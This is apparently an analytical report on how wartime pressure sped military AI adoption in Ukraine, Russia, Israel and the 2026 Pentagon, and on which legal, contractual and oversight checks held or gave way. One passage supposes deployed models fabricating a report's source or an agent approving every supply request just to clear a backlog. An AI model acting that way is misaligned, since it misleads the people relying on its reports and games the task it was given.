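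### How a company gets a weapon to the front

Brave1 is a Ukrainian government agency that helps defence companies develop products and get them to soldiers. More than 100 companies have used its secure data store to train AI on battlefield recordings. Brave1 also runs an online market where units can choose from 46 AI products, including ones for target recognition and terminal guidance. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) says this pipeline moves commercial technology into combat within weeks.

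In July 2025 Brave1 opened testing to foreign companies through "Test in Ukraine", which also gives them performance data and advice from soldiers. The head of Brave1 advertised the programme's speed by saying "there's no need to wait months for testing permits" (quoted in Sullivan). Sullivan concludes that the programme is fast because it lacks the safeguards that would normally apply to an untested weapon.

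Several changes removed or shortened a step between an idea and its use in combat.

| Step | Who changed it and how | Usual time | Wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test a foreign weapon | Brave1, through "Test in Ukraine" | Months | Almost immediate |
| Getting commercial technology into combat | The Ukrainian government, through Brave1 | 5–10 years for a Western programme | Weeks |
| Buying what a unit urgently needs | Charities such as Come Back Alive, which raise money from the public | A state purchase | Days |
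| Training a pilot to hit a target | Developers, by automating the last stretch | Many hours of flying | 30 minutes to a day |
| Modifying the Russian Lancet drone | Its maker, by working from operators' reports without formal certification | Months | Weeks |

These figures need some caution. Most come from people who promote the programmes or want Western armies to imitate them. The figure of five to ten years is for Western weapons programmes, not Ukraine's own practice before the war, and those programmes also build much larger things than a drone module.

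A new kind of guidance took about one to two years, and only improvements to existing products took weeks. The Fourth Law developed its module over nearly two years. NORDA's founders started the company in 2024, spent much of that year testing a prototype and supplied units on a large scale in 2025. Russian developers first presented Tyuvik, a drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen, in June 2024 and announced mass production in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. One to two years is still several times as fast as a Western programme.

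Ukraine kept some brakes in place. Its military still has to codify a module (enter it in the official catalogue under NATO standards) before buying it in bulk, though it has sped this process up. Operators can override the software, and the ministry says a human makes the final decision on every target. Ukrainian legislation doesn't define autonomous weapons, so there was no law on them to remove.

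Foreign companies that use "Test in Ukraine" do appear to bypass a brake, since no testing office can reject their weapons first. But soldiers can and do reject weapons afterwards. The American company Skydio had designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. Russian jammers defeated it, and Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian units suffered. Its staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times and built a drone that could resist jamming and fly without GPS. Market accountability, which Sullivan expects to be weak in military affairs, worked well here because the customer could see the failure and buy something else, a power that civilians under a drone's flight path lack.

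### The Bumblebee

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, financed a quadcopter called the Bumblebee that Ukrainian forces began using by early 2025. It can highlight soldiers, vehicles and bunkers before the pilot notices them and fly the last part of an attack on its own.

The New York Times describes one attack near the village of Borysivka, on the Russian border. Jammers had twice stopped a Ukrainian pilot's ordinary drones from hitting warehouses where a Russian drone team was hiding. A second pilot tried with a Bumblebee. He and his navigator compared the camera image with a map, agreed on the building, and released the drone. It lost contact on the way down and hit an outer wall. They could not tell whether it had harmed anyone, but they expected the Russians to move.

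The manufacturer's pamphlet claims that Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and pilots say they have flown thousands since. DroneXL (2026) traces the claimed direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent to the same pamphlet, which is poor evidence because it is sales material, even if the figure matches what people told CSIS about other systems. Russian engineers who took apart a damaged Bumblebee praised its electronics, noted faults typical of a prototype and predicted that the technology would prove itself. Their report is better evidence that the drone worked, because they had no reason to exaggerate its quality, but it gives no hit rate.

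### Russia's Lancet and its imported chips

The Lancet, made by the Russian company ZALA, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. Ruzic cites trackers that recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. Each Lancet costs about $30,000 to $35,000, and its targets have included artillery and air-defence systems worth millions.

Russia claims that 77.7 per cent of its Lancet drones hit their targets. The decimal point makes the figure look more exact than it can be. If the count is based on published videos, it will leave out many failures, because drone crews have little reason to publish a miss. Ruzic admits that Russian secrecy makes failure rates hard to check, yet uses the Lancet as his main example of cheap weapons that work better than carefully tested ones. The Lancet's price supports part of his argument even without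 a reliable hit rate. If only one in five hit, destroying a target would still cost only about $175,000, and the target may be worth several million.

It is also unclear how much of this success comes from AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) says only that the Lancet "reportedly" has AI-based targeting. In January 2026, a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun after a reconnaissance drone found the gun and sent its coordinates.

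Export controls are an unusual institutional brake, because foreign governments impose them on an army that wants to adopt AI faster. Despite the controls on Russia, its Lancet drones contained smuggled Jetson modules, small AI computers made by the American company Nvidia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study of Russia's whole drone industry, identified 705 parts relevant to AI in drones that Ukraine had recovered. American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory chips, while Chinese companies had made less than 9 per cent of all the parts. Many were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to control. The controls may still have raised Russia's costs, and Ruzic says that shortages of Western parts disrupt production and lower quality.

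Russia seems to have gone further than Ukraine in removing human control from drones. Ukrainian engineers who examined a Russian drone called the V2U found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment that would let an operator control it. In combat, V2Us have flown through jammed areas, chosen targets and used painted markings to stay in groups. CSIS concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous. A few months earlier, the New York Times had written that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. The evidence that the V2U does so is indirect, but a drone with no radio link to a pilot has to either follow instructions set before take-off or make its own decisions.

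CSIS says Russia keeps developing the V2U drone even though it has caused Ukrainian civilian casualties. Russian engineers do quickly fix a drone that misses military targets. This contrast is the clearest wartime support for Sullivan's point about who bears the consequences of mistakes.

The Russian state did not plan most of this. CSIS finds that volunteers and civilian engineers often build the first version of a drone in a workshop, and the government pays for mass production only after the drone has worked in battle. The slow procurement office is therefore still involved, but only after the experiment. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone, followed this path. Private drone schools also teach the new models faster than official schools do.

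### Israel's target-finding software

Israel's Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) and Lavender are decision-support systems. According to Mishra and colleagues, both systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender proposes people.

The rate Sullivan cites for Gaza, 100 targets a day, would come to 36,500 over a full year, or 730 times the earlier 50 a year. That ratio probably overstates the software's effect, because the army presumably also had more analysts, more drones over Gaza and more enemy activity to observe than in an ordinary year, all of which would have raised the number without AI. The rate also counts proposed targets, not attacks.

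Mishra and colleagues say the systems support "high-precision targeting", while Sullivan treats their performance as unknown. Sullivan's view is safer because neither work offers an independent measurement. Even a precise strike can hit the wrong person if the software has wrongly identified who lives in a house.

People also dispute whether human approval was a serious check. A single team working around the clock to review 100 targets a day would have an average of 14 minutes for each, while ten teams sharing the work would have more than two hours. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing how many officers reviewed the targets and how often they rejected one.

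The Israeli systems had a large effect without spreading widely through the army. Ukraine has to fit guidance to hundreds of thousands of drones before the technology changes the war, but one program in one headquarters can supply targets to a whole air force. An army that is slow to train its soldiers or reorganise its units could still adopt such a program quickly. Hamas had no comparable AI, so the pressure on Israel came from fighting a war rather than from a technological race.

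### Cheap aircraft with human pilots

One objection to using Ukraine as evidence of fast AI adoption is that cheap drones, not AI, spread so quickly there. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines by remote control. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly part of its route by itself, but its operators mostly steer the final approach.

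The objection was largely right until 2025, because immature technology delayed adoption more than testing rules or lawyers did. CSIS found that autonomy in the strict sense was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that the AI revolution had not arrived. Terminal guidance had to wait for cheap computers, training data and software that could follow a moving truck, and a war can speed up that kind of engineering less than it can cut paperwork.

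The objection had weakened by 2026. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI guidance spread widely among FPVs in 2025 and then among medium-range drones in 2026. The medium-range drones began attacking Russian supply convoys that spring. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI. The Hornet, made by the same company as the Bumblebee, can fly more than 200 kilometres. Ten thousand is a tiny share of the drones Ukraine makes in three months, but Hornets can reach targets that FPVs can't.

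A second version of the objection concerns drones in general. In 2022 the political scientists Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and colleagues argued in the journal *International Security* that drones had not revolutionised war. They described a contest between hiding and finding, in which air defences and jamming can stop drones, and drones need support from other forces to be useful. They studied earlier wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where armies used far fewer drones.

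The later years of the war in Ukraine support this argument only in part. Drones clearly do most of the damage. Ukrainian officials said drones accounted for four in five Russian targets destroyed or damaged in 2025, and in September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov claimed they accounted for 95 per cent of strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). These figures may be too high, because the officials have promoted drones for years and drones, unlike artillery, film their own hits. But even a much lower share would be remarkable for a weapon that was scarce in early 2023.

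The contest between hiding and finding has continued, however. Soldiers hang nets over roads and weld cages onto vehicles. Jamming led to both AI and fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable. Drone crews also depend on outside suppliers. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews who hunt Russian drones, and Kryzhanivska reports that after three days all missions using the service had failed. A supplier's settings stopped missions that no Ukrainian law or testing office would have stopped. Such disruptions give Ukraine another reason to want drones that need no connection.

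Sceptics also doubt that many successful strikes add up to victory. Events in Ukraine (2026) cites an analyst, Clément Molin, who located more than 1,000 medium-range strikes in the first part of 2026 but estimated that they hit at most 1 to 5 per cent of vehicles on key roads. Drivers use these roads repeatedly, so if each trip carried a 2 per cent risk, a driver would have a 45 per cent chance of being hit within 30 trips. If the estimate describes the whole period instead, the danger is much lower. In either case, Ukraine would still need infantry to take ground from an army short of supplies. AI-guided drones have made movement near the front much more dangerous, but so far they have not replaced the other parts of an army.

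Whether armies adopt drones matters more to the question of institutional brakes than whether drones decide wars. Ukraine and Russia both adopted them before anyone could prove they would bring victory.

### Whether an army at peace could do the same

Ruzic compares three ways of adopting military AI. Western governments put legality, reliability and accountability first and accept long delays. Russia puts weapons into combat early and improves them there, accepting more failures and little ethical review. He thinks China is trying to combine good technology with fast adoption through state direction, but he infers this from outward signs because China's institutions are so closed.

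Ruzic treats Ukraine separately because he doesn't think its system could survive in peacetime. Charities can raise money for drones within days because people fear losing their country. Engineers work beside front-line units and accept the danger for the same reason, and the public tolerates fewer rules. He concludes that other armies can copy parts of the system, such as placing engineers with units or paying companies based on how weapons perform, but that without a comparable war they cannot reproduce the conditions that made it so fast.

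If so, Ukraine is weak evidence for what the United States and China will do while they are at peace. American officers may worry about a war over Taiwan, but they don't have enemy jammers to test against or a daily list of failed missions. An army at peace that removes a testing rule may not discover the faults the test would have found, because it has no enemy to expose them.

Russia complicates the argument that armies adopt AI quickly only when their nation's existence is threatened. No foreign army was about to conquer Russia, yet Ruzic himself says its engineers modify drones within weeks. Israel also adopted its targeting systems while fighting a much weaker enemy. All three countries were in combat. Ukraine's desperation may explain why volunteers and charities did so much, but ordinary wartime losses seem to be enough to make an army skip certification.

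Ruzic's hopes for peacetime reform are harder to support. He wants panels that review the ethics of a test within 72 hours instead of six months, and development cycles of at most 12 months. He cites Replicator, with its 18 to 24 months from concept to use, as a model. But Replicator fell far short of its target, even with the support of senior leaders. His proposed panels could still work as a brake if they had the power to refuse a test, though three days is very little time to find out how a new AI system fails.

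Armies at peace can take the easier option of buying what others have tested in war. Britain has signed an agreement for access to Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. German companies send software updates to Ukraine and learn from the results. In July 2026 the Hornet flew in a demonstration at a US Marine Corps exercise in California. An army that buys such a weapon benefits from Ukraine's looser rules without changing its own. But the software was trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI weapons can fail unexpectedly in surroundings unlike those where they were tested.

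## The Pentagon's 2026 attempt to adopt AI at wartime speed

In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to weigh risks as if it were at war. Unlike Ukraine, the United States was not fighting for its survival, so his orders are a good test of whether leaders can overcome slow procurement without that pressure. The test is imperfect because the United States went to war with Iran seven weeks later, but Iran did not threaten its survival.

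### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth signed the memorandum on 9 January, and the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, adopted it as its AI strategy. He gave four main orders:

- Seven "pace-setting projects" must report progress every month, and the units that will use them must give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July.
- The latest commercial AI models must be in use within 30 days of their public release.
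- A Barrier Removal Board will meet monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will go to the Pentagon's head of cost assessment for "resourcing adjustment".

The last of these is more a threat than a penalty, since a review may not lead to any cuts. But an officer planning an exercise would probably add some AI to avoid a review, whether or not the AI helped.

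Two less prominent orders may matter as much. One gives an office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. The other bases future funding for AI tools mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions, which gives managers a reason to report large numbers of users.

In the same memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". If he meant alignment in the technical sense, he accepted that the Pentagon would use models that sometimes do things nobody intended. For example, a chatbot might invent a source for a report, or an agent told to clear a backlog of supply requests might simply approve them all.

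However, Hegseth didn't define the word, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning quickly and measuring how long work takes. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "aligned" means that one policy agrees with another, so he may have meant only that projects shouldn't wait until every office agrees. The technical reading seems likelier in a document about AI, and it would mean tolerating more mistakes by machines. But the other reading would also weaken a safeguard, because projects could go ahead over the objections of officials who might have caught those mistakes.

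The sentence also treats very different jobs alike. If clerks wait a month for a better chatbot, little is lost, and most of the chatbot's mistakes do little harm. In targeting, both delay and error can kill people, and it is much less obvious which risk is greater.

### The seven projects

| Project | Aim | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | No demonstration announced by mid-August |
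| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike | Launch announced on 25 June |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of war | No demonstration announced by mid-August |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years | No demonstration announced by mid-August |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret | No demonstration announced by mid-August |
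| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading AI models | Almost 1.7 million users by early July |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop a standard way to build AI agents for office work | Staff built hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil |

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed the July deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. The claim about its silence is slightly too strong. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in late June the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, which scans intelligence and gives commanders options within seconds. However, announcing a system is much easier than having a combat unit demonstrate that it works.

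Some demonstrations may also have taken place in secret, because Hegseth asked for reports to senior officials rather than the public. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and so has an interest in finding gaps. Still, both authors favour wider military use of AI and think many of the old barriers deserved to go.

The two office projects have the most visible results, but one of them, GenAI.mil, was running before Hegseth signed the memorandum. The five combat and intelligence projects, which were supposed to prove that the Pentagon could move faster, have produced little that outsiders can check.

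### The 30-day limit

GenAI.mil is the easiest place to check the 30-day limit, because officials announced in advance which companies' models would join it. The platform launched with Google's Gemini. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth promised in a January speech that xAI's Grok would go live "later this month". OpenAI announced on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would join too. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both products arrived on 31 August. That was seven months after Grok's promised date and 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

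These delays measure how long it takes to add a new company, whereas Hegseth's 30-day limit runs from a model's release. Google may have updated Gemini within 30 days of each release. But any model that OpenAI or xAI released before August reached GenAI.mil too late, so the Pentagon missed the limit for two of the platform's three suppliers. A planned fourth supplier, Anthropic, never joined because it and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the use of its models.

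Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that "months of security testing" preceded the launch. If that testing was the main cause of the delay, an institutional brake slowed the release of a tool that helps people fill in travel forms, despite the defence secretary's written order.

However, this brake covered only security. Kane and Chaudhry explain that a security authorisation determines whether software would endanger the network it runs on, not whether its answers are correct. They argue that the Pentagon doesn't have enough people or equipment to test correctness independently. Months of security testing therefore don't show that anyone measured how often ChatGPT gets military questions wrong.

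Authorisation does not seem to have generally become faster. Courtney put the usual wait at three to six months or longer, while Kane and Chaudhry say it can take 12 to 18 months. They cite a survey from the middle of 2026 in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a wait of less than six months. Respondents may have been thinking of systems that are harder to authorise than a chatbot, but none of these figures is close to 30 days. A presidential memorandum in June still repeated the one-month demand.

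Kane and Chaudhry also think the limit could defeat its own purpose, because if testers rush, soldiers will discover a model's faults in the field and stop using it. This is plausible for software that fails visibly, but soldiers are less likely to abandon a system whose mistakes look like good answers.

The Pentagon can also approve the use of a model months before the model is delivered. In May it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in late September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, still described putting GenAI.mil's models on secret and top-secret networks as a future step.

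### What the board could waive

The Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own rules, but not laws passed by Congress. Its reach is still wide, because the Pentagon's rules cover much of testing, certification, security authorisation, contracting and hiring, the areas where Hegseth wanted to remove obstacles. If the board waived a safety test altogether, it would fully bypass an institutional brake.

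Kane and Chaudhry credit the board with progress but don't name any requirement it waived, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a list. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board has been waiving duplicate forms or safety tests. Sullivan worried that secrecy hides the mistakes of military AI, and in this case it also hides which checks the AI went through.

Much of the remaining delay comes from shortages that no waiver can fix. A new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance before starting useful work. The Pentagon has too few people who can build, buy or test these models. It is also short of computing power, partly because it can't process secret data in ordinary commercial data centres. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the spread of AI "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants models no bigger than each task requires.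 That fits poorly with an order to install the newest models within a month.

Officials can also keep their old habits after the rules change. Congress has passed a law allowing one service to rely on another's security authorisation, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the second service often still repeats the whole review. This may be partly because an official who accepts someone else's approval could still be blamed if the software lets an intruder in. Hegseth's orders include threats against those who delay but no protection for those who approve something too quickly.

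### Trying GenAI.mil and using it

People across the Pentagon took up GenAI.mil very quickly. About 80,000 staff were using generative AI before the platform opened in December 2025. By 9 January, the day of the memorandum, more than 800,000 people had used the platform, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports a total of almost 1.7 million by early July. Nearly half of the July total had therefore tried the platform before the new strategy could have had any effect.

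Orders from the top nevertheless worked in the platform's case. Hegseth invited the whole workforce to use it, and Vincent reports that the Navy made it the service's mandatory AI platform. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the earlier rules on using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that". He added that staff already used such tools at home and knew what they could do. The order removed an obstacle for people who already wanted the product, which is much easier than making officers accept one they distrust.

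Michael's remarks in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) suggest that staff mostly use the platform for ordinary tasks, such as drafting job descriptions and summarising documents. He claimed that a report to Congress that once took 200 hours now takes five. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used the platform to write its best report in five years. Neither official identified the report he described. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Glassman said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved.

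Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they don't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. A civilian employer, such as an insurance company, could give its staff a chatbot just as quickly. The platform is therefore weak evidence that military rivalry overrides caution about dangerous uses.

The number of people who have tried a tool is also a poor measure of how much they use it. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", which is hard to reconcile with earlier usage figures. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and just over 57 million prompts by late May, or about 44 prompts per person in more than five months. At one prompt each working day, they would have reached that total in about nine weeks.

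Mazol's estimate in September was more modest. He said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. That half million is about 29 per cent of the users and 17 per cent of a workforce of three million.

But in the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher figure from another official. Two million people can't have used the platform in a week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. Mazol may have repeated the July total, which would have been out of date after ChatGPT arrived, or the higher figure may count visits instead of people. If it counts people, about two thirds of the staff now use the platform every week, which would be real adoption by most standards.

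### Civilian offices

*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) compares AI use by Pentagon staff with AI use by American firms. By Michael's numbers, about 43 per cent of Pentagon staff were using AI in June. In a Census Bureau survey the month before, 19.5 per cent of firms used it, or 36.1 per cent of those with more than 250 employees. The survey would count the Pentagon as a single adopter however many of its staff used AI, so these figures can't measure its apparent lead over business.

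It is fairer to compare Pentagon staff with other workers. In the survey that the AI Futures Project cited, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, while Mazol's near-daily users are only 17 per cent of the Pentagon's staff. The survey's standard is looser than near-daily use, and Glassman points out that many Pentagon employees are mechanics who don't sit at a computer. Even so, Mazol's figures don't suggest that the Pentagon uses AI much more than other offices do.

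Civilian use of AI is also growing, without pressure from a military rival. Federal agencies disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses in 2025, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. Cheap commercial chatbots may therefore explain more of GenAI.mil's growth than fear of China does. The Brookings Institution found that a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture and trouble with procurement still slowed the agencies down. The Pentagon has the same problems.

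### Maven's long start

Maven matters more to the argument about rivalry because it helps commanders choose and strike targets. Its rapid growth in 2026 followed years of slower growth. The project began in 2017 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*) and took more than eight years to reach about 50,000 users, in January 2026. By late September it had more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

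Mazol linked the doubling to the war with Iran and didn't mention the memorandum, but the orders may also have helped. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the budget. The war and the orders came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. The software and its supplier were already in place. A limited war could speed up the spread of a mature product, but there is no sign it could have replaced the eight years of development.

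In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can pay, and it may spend less.

User numbers are a weak measure of Maven's adoption, as they are of GenAI.mil's. From 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own Maven accounts, and some of those accounts will probably go unused. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This is a better sign of adoption, because staff have to use Maven once the older systems are gone. Maven has also spread from intelligence into logistics, readiness and budgeting.

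In 2024 tests by an Army corps, the latest with public results, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software may well have improved since then, but the number of users doubled without any newer public accuracy figure. Hospitals similarly installed Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had checked it, though a wrong target usually has worse consequences.

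### Speed by type of system

| Type of system | Evidence | Typical speed | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and office tools | From 80,000 to almost 1.7 million users in under seven months | Months | Security testing, computing power |
| Decision-support software | Maven's users doubled in eight months, after more than eight years of growth | Years to develop, months to spread | Scattered data, computing power |
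| Cyber operations | One agency reportedly had a model before its release, while the Army was still looking for defensive agents | Very uneven | Fear of creating new weaknesses |
| Drones | Replicator delivered hundreds in about two years; a new command is due in October 2027 | Years | Supply, scattered programmes, the need for new laws |
| Major weapons | First usable capability | More than 12 years | Fixed requirements, budgets and contracts |

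This order mostly fits Horowitz's theory. Hegseth's orders had the clearest results for the products that the theory predicts would spread quickly anyway.

Cyber operations are a partial exception, because a specialist agency that badly wants a tool may not need an order from the top to adopt it. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the National Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos before the public could, while the administration was trying to ban the company's products from government. If the report is right, the agency got a new model faster than Hegseth's 30-day limit required.

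The Army was more careful. It wants agents that watch its networks and act against intruders automatically, but in August it was still asking companies how to build them safely. An Army official warned in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) that enemies could attack the agents. The Army was cautious because it has capable enemies, not because a rule required it, so in this case rivalry strengthened a brake on AI.

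In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, almost 21 months after the memorandum, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must pass a law to create a command of this kind, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive that requirement. In case Congress refuses, the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

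They also set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for instructing the services on career fields for robotics, which could be a first step towards the promotion path that Rosen thought a major change requires.

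## Which checks on military AI gave way and which held

The test for each check is who could still have stopped a system in 2026, since speed alone doesn't show whether a check works. Civilian regulators mostly never had that power over armed forces. One AI company tried to prohibit two uses of its models by contract, and the Pentagon excluded the company. The Pentagon's own oversight programme was understaffed, and human approval of targets came under great strain in the war with Iran. The strongest remaining checks are a few laws passed by Congress, most of them narrow.

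### Laws that leave out armed forces

The European Union's AI Act is one of the main legal brakes on civilian AI, but it doesn't apply to most military systems. Article 2(3) exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private companies as well as governments, so a firm that builds targeting software for an army doesn't have to follow the Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

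The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. If a police force borrows an army's software for recognising people in drone footage and uses it to watch a football crowd, the Act applies, even if the loan lasts only a day. The Act also applies to products sold for both military and civilian use.

EU lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption in the Act's preamble. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and the lawmakers thought international law was a better framework for the use of lethal force. International law restricts attacks, but no international regulator inspects a weapon before an army may use it. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check for themselves whether their new weapons would be lawful.

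Other civilian rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence, and the White House's 2025 rules for federal agencies that use AI do not cover national security systems.

Liability is weaker too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from lawsuits over design faults if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about. The developer of a commercial language model may not qualify, because the Pentagon doesn't specify how to train the model. But the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes harm from combat in wartime, and some courts have given contractors similar protection.

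European legislators exempted military AI by an ordinary vote, so they did not bypass an institutional check. The exemption is also not good evidence that rivalry overrides caution, because the law never restrained military AI in the first place. But it does weaken any forecast that relies on civilian law to slow military adoption.

### The two limits Anthropic wanted to keep

A supplier can restrict how its AI is used even where the law does not. Anthropic's usage policy limits what customers may do with its models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic had relaxed the policy for the Pentagon, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

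These limits existed only in a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon had worked under them without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

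The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every Department of War contract for AI services, telling officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, an objection that would weaken as models improved. He opposed mass surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and better models would make that objection stronger.

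The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic.
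- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation.
- **4 March:** Anthropic received notice of it. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator as well as its technology chief, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- **9 March:** Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

Congress designed this power for security threats, not contract disputes. It passed the older of the two laws Hegseth used because it feared attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

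### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under the newer one go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Judge Rita Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The Pentagon's older supply-chain law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
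| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Finding about Anthropic | Not a supply-chain risk | A supply-chain risk, whatever its motives |
| Did officials violate the Constitution? | Yes, by retaliating against a critic and giving it no chance to respond first | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

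Lin found that Anthropic could not disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which the government had argued it might do. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

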